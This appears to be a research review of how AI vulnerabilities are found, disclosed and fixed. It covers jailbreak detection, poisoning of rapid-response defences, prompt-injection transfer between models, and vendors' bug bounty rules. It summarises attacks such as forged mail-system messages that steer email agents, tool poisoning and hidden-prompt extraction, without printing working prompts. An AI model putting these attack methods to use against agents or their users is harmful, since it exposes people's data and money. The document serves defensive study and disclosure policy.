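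Retraining the detector every week reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The detector learned from its own judgements about the new prompts, which worked as well as having people label them all. This was possible because most jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognise each new version from its resemblance to earlier ones.

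To detect completely new attacks, the team took the suspicious part of a prompt, attached it to questions already known to be harmful and checked whether a model answered them. This method missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught some that the detector had missed.

These results suggest that a vendor with many users can learn a lot about attacks from its own traffic. Published research should matter more to a small vendor, which may not see a new jailbreak until long after it has spread elsewhere. Both conclusions are tentative because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

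*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic now uses rapid response as part of its safeguards, and that attackers can corrupt how such a defence learns from new attacks. Vendors therefore have to be careful about which examples they accept, including those from outsiders.

### When knowing the attack adds little

Some newer defences benefit little from training on jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. After training only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training raised this to 96.6%. A version trained only on jailbreaks written by people rejected the most attacks, 98.3%, but also refused slightly more harmless requests.

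The contrast with rapid response probably has to do with how good each defence was at the start. Peng and colleagues began with a guard that their jailbreaks could already get past, so examples could improve it a lot. A defence that already recognises harmful requests under most disguises will improve less from an example of another disguise. If such defences become common, publishing another variation on a known jailbreak will help defenders less than it once did, but a new kind of attack may still be worth publishing.

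Other tests hold back whole categories of attack to see whether a detector can recognise them without having seen examples. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found that detection worked better for some types of jailbreak than for others, partly because removing a large category left less training data. *Jev-IDS* (2026) describes a similar test on ordinary network attacks. Its detector caught 62% of attacks of unfamiliar types with no labelled examples, 75% with one example from a different type, and 72% with eight examples. A few examples may mainly show a detector what kind of thing to look for.

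Detection rates can mislead when reported without the rate of false alarms. A conventional detector in the same study caught every unfamiliar attack in one condition, but about 40% of what it flagged was harmless.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, so none of these figures establishes how much protection a defence would give against a determined attacker.

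### Whether one vendor's flaw matters to another

The case for telling every vendor about a flaw depends on transfer, meaning whether an attack built against one model also works on another. The largest recent measurement of transfer comes from a public prompt injection contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

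Attacks that had beaten the most robust model transferred to other models more often than attacks that had beaten a weaker one. The 44 attacks that had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on only 1% of tries against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked on 25% to 64% of tries against more vulnerable models.

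The higher transfer rates are more impressive than they look, because an attack often fails even when repeated on the model it originally beat. On the Claude and GPT models, such reruns succeeded at least half the time, but by no means always. Some of the transfer may still be a result of how the contest worked, since participants could see what succeeded on one model and adapt it for others. The sample of 44 attacks is also small.

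Other studies found the same asymmetry. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that, in an earlier contest with 22 models, attacks that succeeded against robust models generally worked on weaker ones, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that had worked on GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average.

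A finder can use this to decide whom to tell. The earlier example assumed that all eight products shared a flaw. Suppose instead that the finder has beaten only the most robust product. At the rates in the contest, the same attack would work on about three to six of the other seven. A finder who has beaten only the weakest product has less reason to alert the vendors of the strongest, but should still alert those whose products are about as weak.

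The contest's organisers gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set to government institutes in the UK and US. They published only 95 attacks, all on Qwen, that had not worked on any closed model. This kept the most dangerous material away from attackers. But it also meant that a company with a weaker model did not receive the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 directly from the organisers, although those were the most likely to work on its own product.

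### Why the rates differ so much

The newest measurements of transfer range from almost none to almost complete. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested two AI agents on web pages that attackers had tuned to mislead a third. On average, the pages compromised the two agents 84% to 95% of the time, nearly as often as they compromised the third. However, the researchers had selected the pages, and all three agents ran on fairly small models.

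In *Heads of Security* (2026), attacks developed against an open OpenAI model succeeded up to 91% of the time on one of Google's smaller models but never on Claude Haiku 4.5. *JailBound* (2026) likewise found that attacks transferred most to open models, less to Google's Gemini, and least to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This fits with *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which testers found jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests for some vendors' newest models but found none for others'.

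*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against widespread transfer. During a public contest, people tried to persuade an AI payment agent to send money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke replayed 2,809 of these attempts on 14 models from eight companies. Only 73 succeeded against any model, and only one succeeded against as many as five.

Uchibeke's results differ from those of the larger contest partly because the teams counted different attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded, while Uchibeke included failures. But even among the 73 attacks in Uchibeke's study that succeeded at least once, transfer was weak. Uchibeke's task was also narrow, with a single payment tool and a clear rule about who could receive money, which probably made the attacks easier to resist. Uchibeke works for a company that sells the safeguard tested in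 the same paper. The company has a reason to stress how well the safeguard works, but no obvious reason to understate transfer.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) warns that unreliable judging can greatly exaggerate how well jailbreaks transfer between models, for example if the judge counts a harmless answer as harmful. Experiments that measure success by whether a payment was made avoid this problem because researchers can check whether the money moved.

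In the same study, across 20 open models and 33 jailbreaks, an attack was more likely to transfer if it was strong on the original model and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways internally. This suggests that shared weaknesses come partly from how models learn language, so a vendor could have the same flaw as a rival without having copied anything.

Low transfer is weaker evidence of safety than high transfer is of danger, because these tests mostly reused attacks unchanged, while an attacker who reads about a flaw can rewrite the prompt for a new target. *Heads of Security* makes this point about its own low scores. A vendor whose model resists the published prompt should test variations before concluding that the report doesn't apply to that model.

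### Incentives, attackers and time

In the AI experiments, the defender always trains on the attack it receives. Real vendors can decline, as Microsoft did over the leak that Checkmarx found in Copilot Chat. The notification experiments left the decision to the recipients, but most of them were website owners and network operators, who may behave quite differently from an AI company with a security team and a reputation to protect.

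An experiment on AI vendors could combine the two designs. Researchers would take a batch of flaws that each affect several products, choose at random which vendors to tell about each flaw, and later test all the products with variations of the attacks. With so few vendors, they would need many flaws to get a reliable result, and the vendors would have to avoid sharing the reports with each other. The researchers would also have to leave some vendors uninformed for a while. The Heartbleed team accepted a nine-day delay, but even that may be hard to justify for a flaw that is not yet public.

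Attackers are harder to include in controlled experiments. The Heartbleed team searched the stored traffic of four networks and found no attempts to exploit the flaw before the announcement. The first attempt came within 22 hours afterwards, and the team eventually counted 692 sources, some of which were services checking whether sites were safe. This suggests that publicity attracted attackers, but both groups of operators had been exposed to the same publicity, so the experiment could not show how many attacks secrecy would have prevented. None of the AI experiments estimates q, the chance that attackers already know about a secret flaw.

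The experiments were also short. The Heartbleed control group lasted only nine days, and *Rapid Response* tested a single round of attack and defence. Even the ten months of data in *JailbreaksOverTime* came from 2023 and did not include attackers reacting to the detector. A vendor that blocks a published jailbreak may push attackers towards methods that are harder to detect, or may make attacks so much work that many give up. Researchers would have to follow the same products and attackers through several rounds of publication to find out which happens more often.

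## What records of software vulnerabilities show

Records of ordinary software vulnerabilities cover many years and include the behaviour of attackers, which the experiments mostly had to leave out. The CVE programme's public list records when each vulnerability became public and which products it affects. Other catalogues add the severity of each vulnerability, the date of the fix and whether attackers have used it. Researchers can use these dates to compare how fast vendors and attackers moved across thousands of cases. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI systems, where many flaws never get a CVE number and a vendor can fix a hosted assistant without telling anyone.

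Records of software vulnerabilities are most useful for AI products that companies install themselves, such as open models and the libraries that load them. They also apply fairly well to flaws that turn out to be in ordinary code, as with much of EchoLeak. They are a poor guide to prompt injection because it has no complete patch, and so no patch date.

Customers are slow to patch installed software, so figures on attacks after disclosure probably overstate the danger of publishing a flaw that the host of an AI product has already fixed. The figures may be about right when a rival vendor has the same flaw and doesn't know about it.

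### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

Economic models predict that vendors work faster when they expect a flaw to become public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues compared this prediction with vendors' actual patching in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), used data from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days but left customers exposed until it arrived.

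Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The team suggested that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors, or that vendors valued its analysis. In either case, good private reports may account for some of the faster response that people credit to publicity.

Finders did not choose at random which flaws to disclose early, so part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves. The data is also at least twenty years old. Finders now commonly give vendors about 90 days before publishing, so a vendor that receives a private report already expects publication. Instant disclosure would probably add less pressure than it did then.

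### What attackers do after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured attacks before and after vulnerabilities were disclosed, using data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They started with malicious files known to exploit published Windows vulnerabilities, then searched the computers' download histories for any that had appeared before the vulnerability became public.

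"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 vulnerabilities, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had used before disclosure. Such vulnerabilities are called zero-days, and nobody had previously identified 11 of the 18 as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

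Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks rose by between 2 and 100,000 times after disclosure. However, they counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards. Antivirus companies write new detection rules once a vulnerability is public, so some of the rise may come from better detection. The number of different malicious files exploiting each vulnerability also rose, by at least 183 times. Bilge and Dumitras thought it more likely that criminals had built a proven attack into other malware than that they had merely repackaged old files, so some of the rise in attacks is probably real.

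The 18 cases are also unusual because attackers already knew about the flaw, so q, the chance that attackers know a secret flaw, was 1, although few attackers may have known. After publication, many more attackers knew, but defenders could also respond for the first time to attacks that had lasted for months. The study can't show what happens when a researcher finds a flaw first, which is the usual case in coordinated disclosure.

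Attacks may rise after a vulnerability is disclosed because disclosure causes extra attacks or because it brings forward attacks that would have happened later anyway. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research on both possibilities. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that disclosing a vulnerability and releasing a patch each make attacks more frequent in the short run. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that disclosure makes attacks come earlier in a vulnerability's life. If attacks mainly come sooner, the harm falls mostly on customers who patch slowly.

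### The surge of 2026

AI has since changed how many vulnerabilities become public. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared common predictions about AI and software security with a decade of public records. From January to October 2026, the CVE list gained 89,749 records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

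Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount. The number of records that vendors issued for their own software grew 2.8-fold, while the number from third parties such as bug bounty programmes grew 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that AI has so far helped code owners the most.

The number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled, which could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. To check, the team sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to produce a fix. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians are just below the deadline, which is consistent with vendors working towards it, but they do not prove that vendors do. The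 median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but that quarter's data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

Those medians include only the vulnerabilities that vendors fixed, so they would not show an increase in ignored reports. Lbath and colleagues therefore also compared how many reports from different programmes led to a fix.

| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
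|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own work (fixed within 90 days) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers (2019 to 2021) | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| syzbot, automated testing of the Linux kernel (fixed within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reports reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
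| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports in each programme that sent them in bulk. The syzbot figures show that this problem existed before AI systems were finding such flaws. The programmes also differ in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the method of delivery may not explain all of the difference in fix rates. Anthropic's reports were recent, and maintainers may still fix more of them. Even so, the figures suggest that sending every flaw to every affected party may not do much to raise security across a sector, because a recipient with little time may not act on a report, particularly if it arrives with hundreds of others.

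### Whether attacks have sped up

Lbath and colleagues also looked at how soon attackers used new vulnerabilities. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has reliable evidence that attackers have used them. Among those listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay between publication and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were on the list by the day of publication, with no trend.

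The security vendor Mandiant found that in 2018 and 2019 the first known attack on a vulnerability came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the average had fallen to 5 days, and Mandiant's estimate for 2025 was minus 7 days, meaning that attacks typically began before the patch. Most of the fall came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI cannot have caused that part.

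On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. This is compatible with the steady delays in CISA's catalogue, because the 2026 figures cover only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, too early to reflect much of the rise. The figures also measure how soon CISA learns of a first attack, so they would not change if many more attackers followed. The NCSC described the attacks as faster and cheaper but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. That suggests attackers were gaining more from automation than from newly published flaws.

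The records contain conflicting evidence on how soon someone else will find a secret flaw. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, earlier estimated that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Lbath and colleagues found that, in software where they could date the code, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Evidently, a decade of searching had left many such bugs unfound.

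By Rescorla's reasoning, that makes rediscovery unlikely, but people using similar AI tools may find the same bug. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. One case can't establish a rediscovery rate, but this one is more consistent with the argument for short embargoes than RAND's estimate is.

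### Project Glasswing

Lbath and colleagues could date the surge but could not determine how much of it AI had caused. Mosk studied a clearer event, Anthropic's launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities and write working attacks with little human help. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. IBM joined in May.

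The partners could use Mythos Preview to defend their own software and open-source software. Independent researchers could use only public models, which were considerably weaker. On a US government test of how well models write working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models at the time.

To estimate what access changed, Mosk needed firms that could not have had it. Anthropic had barred companies controlled from China since September 2025, so Mosk compared the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The calculation was

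effect of access = proportional change at Glasswing firms − proportional change at Chinese firms

If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference is the effect of access. Before the launch, Glasswing firms each published an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month. Mosk estimates that access raised this by about 120%, or 36 more a month. The number of vulnerabilities with a high potential impact rose faster, to about two and a half times its earlier level.

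The firms were probably publishing new flaws found by the new model, not a backlog of old reports. Mosk measured the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the vulnerability, which fell from 75 days to 22. A backlog would have raised it. The number of vulnerabilities that firms credited to their own security teams also rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32.

### Whether Chinese firms are a fair comparison

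The result depends on Chinese firms being a good guide to what the Glasswing firms would have done without the model. China requires vendors to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. Tightening these rules after the launch would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made the model's effect look larger than it was, but disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month, and more independent researchers received credit for them. Mosk acknowledges that public data can't reveal vulnerabilities that officials kept out of every database.

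The firms also differ greatly in size. The average Chinese firm in the sample published less than one vulnerability a month, and five firms accounted for about two-thirds of the Chinese total. The two largest contributors, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. When Mosk kept only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the estimated increase was about 90%.

A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, gives a much smaller increase of about 40%, which is only weakly significant. The increase may be smaller partly because this comparison stops in May, before Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, and the estimated effect was larger from June onwards. Anthropic had also given access at launch to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. If some of the 26 firms were among them, the comparison would understate the effect.

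Anthropic's ban denied the Chinese firms access to all its models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, as well as Mythos Preview. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. That may be too low, because the calculation counts March towards the earlier change, although the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month. A different statistical model, without this adjustment, gives an increase of more than 200%. There is good evidence that better models led to more disclosures, but the often-repeated figure of a doubling depends on the choice of comparison.

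### Whether attackers used the extra vulnerabilities

The Glasswing firms' extra disclosures gave attackers much more to read. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms.

The Chinese comparison is weaker for attacks than it was for disclosures. Attacks on Chinese products mostly target routers and cameras, and the median delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack is 175 days, compared with zero for the Glasswing firms. Only eight vulnerabilities in Chinese products had known attacks within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Mosk therefore repeated the test with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. The fall over one month was no longer statistically significant, but the share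 exploited within three months fell by about two-thirds, from 1.9%. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

The share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall without attacks becoming less common. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 342 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. If the firms publish twice as many and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves but no customer is safer. This is roughly what happened, since the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The numbers are so small that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

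The number of zero-days also stayed at about four a month. If the model were finding flaws before attackers could use them, that number should eventually fall. It may be too soon to tell, because most of the zero-days that attackers used between April and September were probably ready before the launch.

A public scoring system that predicts attacks rated the extra vulnerabilities about as dangerous as earlier ones, and the share with public attack code stayed about the same relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Attackers may have had more vulnerabilities than they had time to use. If so, each further publication would add less danger than the one before, at least until AI lets attackers work through the vulnerabilities faster.

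Mosk measured the effect of access to a model, not of publication. The Glasswing firms found more flaws, fixed them and published them, and the study has no comparison group that found and fixed the same flaws without publishing them. The study is therefore only indirect evidence on publication, and mainly on publishing flaws that vendors have already fixed. It does not show that publishing a flaw is safe when seven other vendors still have it.

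### Where outside researchers went

Vendors with better tools compete with the outsiders who look for vulnerabilities in their code to earn bounties. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with a vulnerability published in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in that code, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and were just as likely to remain active.

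Vendors without the model received more attention from experienced researchers, which could raise the security baseline. But the change per researcher was small. Researchers who had mainly studied the Glasswing firms reported about one fewer vulnerability at those firms every two years, and part of that decline may have begun before the launch.

Reports from outsiders to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, from about 18 to 54 per firm per month, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. The fall therefore applies to established researchers, not to outsiders as a whole. Lbath and colleagues found a similar influx of newcomers across the CVE list, where first-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026.

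### From a fix to a protected user

The Glasswing vendors fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative as quickly as before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this result covers only flaws that vendors both fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Many of the other vulnerabilities may still have been waiting for a fix.

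Mosk also could not see when customers installed the fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. In an older study of large companies, a patch for software on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of those computers. Automatic updates help, but less than one might hope. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates took 27 days to patch half, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

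Releasing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, even if the vendor publishes nothing else. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn public patches into working attacks on browsers within hours. The research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks against six releases of the Firefox browser using only information that was public when each release came out. Withholding a technical report therefore does less than it used to to protect users who are slow to install fixes. A company that runs an open model with its own AI software has to install each fix before someone uses it to develop an attack.

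## How AI vendors receive and answer reports

A private report leads to a fix only if the vendor accepts it. Cattell and colleagues point out that when a vendor of ordinary software rejects a report, the finder can only publish and hope that public pressure works. A vendor's rules on which reports it accepts therefore affect which flaws become public before anyone has fixed them.

### Where a finder can send a report

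Piao and colleagues looked for the reporting policies that 264 AI vendors had in 2025. They took the vendors from nine AI categories in product lists by Gartner, a technology research firm. For each vendor, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web and a collection of the standard files in which websites publish security contacts, then checked the vendor's own site. They found 168 policies, some of them only an email address with a few lines of text.

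The team divided each policy into standard parts, such as scope, rewards and legal terms. It took 422 passages about AI flaws from the 48 policies that mentioned them and labelled each passage by theme. Two researchers first tested the method by separately labelling the same 100 passages, and their labels agreed closely.

The researchers found no reporting channel for 36% of the vendors. They may have missed some channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too. Another 40% of vendors ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks.

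Companies that build their own models did much better. Only 8% lacked a reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. A finder whose attack works on a leading model and on a dozen smaller products can therefore probably reach the model's developer but not all the other vendors, which makes it harder to raise the security baseline.

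Low pay does not seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Which AI flaws vendors accept

The policies that mention AI often list the kinds of flaw they accept or exclude. The counts below are small, but the pattern is fairly clear.

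| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission for | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

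Vendors readily accept reports of flaws they can describe as familiar security failures, such as one customer reading another's data. They also accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property. They are much less willing to accept reports that concern only what a model says. Someone who finds a prompt that exposes private data can therefore improve the chance of acceptance by reporting it as a data leak.

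Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors say how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in detail what they want and often provide examples or testing guides. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, mostly just add AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The remaining eight, which included OpenAI at the time, send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.

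The 115 "silent" vendors accept security reports but do not mention AI, though they may still act on reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no rule on AI flaws but patched one that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. Another 49 of these vendors use bounty platforms whose forms let finders select an AI category, but nobody can tell in advance whether the vendor will accept the report.

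The label for the third profile, "restrictive", is misleading because 96 of its 103 vendors have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. A start-up that hasn't set up a security address may welcome an email about a flaw. The boundaries between profiles are also approximate, since the proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53, more than the 48 policies that mention AI.

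These policy texts cannot show how vendors handle reports in practice. A vendor may reject a report that its policy seems to cover, or accept one that the policy excludes. Ten vendors also ran private bounty programmes whose rules only invited researchers could see.

### Vendors' reasons for exclusion

Eight vendors exclude flaws that have no demonstrable effect on security. Google, for example, says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason not to pay for a report that a chatbot gave a rude answer, but a poor one when the user means to harm somebody else. The spies who misused Claude in 2025 worked in their own sessions to attack other organisations.

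Seven vendors say that the reported behaviour is expected. This is reasonable for isolated mistakes, such as a spam filter missing a message, but the vendor itself decides which behaviour counts as expected.

Reproducibility is a problem for five vendors. They could waste a lot of time on a strange answer that never appears again. But attackers can repeat an attack that usually fails. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is

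1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A vendor could ask for a success rate instead of rejecting such reports. OpenAI's new bounty for safety flaws accepts prompt injections against its agents if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it would exclude the attack in this example.

Four vendors, including GitHub, accept a low risk in exchange for a more useful product. They have to make this trade-off, since an assistant that refused everything suspicious would be useless. But their customers bear much of the risk and can judge it only if the vendors tell them about it.

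Two vendors say they cannot fix the flaw directly, but a vendor can often limit the damage, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. Reports could show where such limits are missing. A bounty can also focus on the most serious cases, as one programme in the study does with universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests.

These reasons mostly justify not paying for every report, but they do much less to justify giving finders no way to submit one. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through a dedicated channel, even if they don't treat them as vulnerabilities.

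### Comparison with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues compared vendors' rules with 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample to see whether the rules cover the problems that occur in practice. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Toxic content, discrimination and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems.

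The policies were closer to academic security research, since papers at four major conferences also concentrated on technical attacks. The mismatch with the incidents probably comes partly from the sources, because journalists notice a chatbot's false claims more easily than a quiet data leak, and security conferences favour technical work. Still, the comparison shows that much of the publicly known harm from AI falls outside what most vendors' security programmes accept.

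Vendors also tended to write their rules late. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample expressly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did so in 2023. Few companies made AI-related changes to their policies before 2023. Seven did so that year, and at least twenty did in 2024. A vendor could still have fixed AI flaws before it wrote rules about them.

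The delay seems shorter for prompt injection, but part of the evidence is doubtful. The study gives 2020 as the date of a note about prompt injection from the work-management software company Asana. Preamble reported its discovery of the attack to OpenAI only in May 2022, so Asana may have added the note later to an older page.

### What researchers' own records show

Some researchers publish records of what vendors did with their reports. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that read and send email. Their attack imitated technical messages from the mail system, such as a storage warning, and presented the action the attacker wanted as the solution. The attack eventually worked on all 63 applications they tested.

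The team contacted the vendors of those applications and of four frameworks that developers use to build such agents, 67 vendors in total. All four framework vendors acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application vendors did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out.

The vendors could have stopped the attack that Wu and colleagues reported. The team built a check that queries the mail server to see whether the claimed problem is real and compares the proposed action with the user's request. With this check, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero in 480 trials. Attackers who know about the check may find a way around it.

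Wu and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers so that attackers could not use them to find unpatched products, but this also kept customers from using them. The secrecy was incomplete as well, because they named the four frameworks and reported that the developers of all four had acknowledged the problem.

Three other records show how much the response can vary. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can infer the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of its encrypted traffic. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) examines attacks that make an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports flaws in systems that AI agents use to trade and make payments.

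| Flaw | Vendors told | Response | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged messages to email agents | 67 | 22 acknowledged it | Unfixed |
| Leaks through encrypted traffic | 28 | Some fixed it, some declined, some never answered | Fixed by at least 4 vendors |
| Leaks of hidden instructions | 6 | All 6 acknowledged it | No standard or effective fix |
| Flaws in agents' payment systems | 3 | 1 declined the reports, 2 had yet to answer | Embargo still running |

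The encrypted-traffic leak had the best result. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft released fixes between August and October 2025. The leak was a conventional breach of confidentiality that vendors could deal with on their own servers. The researchers also gave vendors about five months, and Microsoft's security team helped reach them. Only four of 28 vendors, or one in seven, released fixes, but these four have so many users that the share of users protected was probably much larger.

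A vendor's acknowledgement of a report is poor evidence that it has fixed the problem. All six vendors acknowledged the leaks of hidden instructions, and Alibaba and Baidu rated them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, but the problem remained. The email agents show that a CVE number is not proof of a fix either.

Researchers can still publish a flaw after a vendor declines their report. Google's bounty programme for open-source software declined the reports on payment agents, and the researchers filed security advisories on GitHub themselves. Their paper came out during the 90-day embargo without the exact code locations or working attacks, which they planned to release in October 2026.

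Vendors may also disagree about who should fix a flaw. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), which examines attacks that reach a model through its connected tools, records five rejections from four organisations and concludes that no layer of the system takes responsibility for security. In tests of 12 frameworks and 18 models, all resistance to the attacks came from the models. The maker of a framework can therefore leave the problem to the model's developer, who can reply that the framework should have checked the text.

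Vendors seem to respond more readily when an attack leads to an ordinary vulnerability. A six-month investigation of AI coding tools found more than thirty flaws, some of which let attackers run their own code. At least 24 of them received CVE numbers, according to OODA Loop's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an ‘IDEsaster’*. This fits the pattern in the written policies, but a handful of records is too few to show how vendors respond in general.

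### Silent fixes and selective reporting

Researchers' tallies may miss repairs. A vendor can fix a hosted product without answering the report, and the researcher will then count the vendor as unresponsive unless someone runs the attack again. Tallies may also overcount repairs if a vendor announces a fix that stops only the reported version of an attack.

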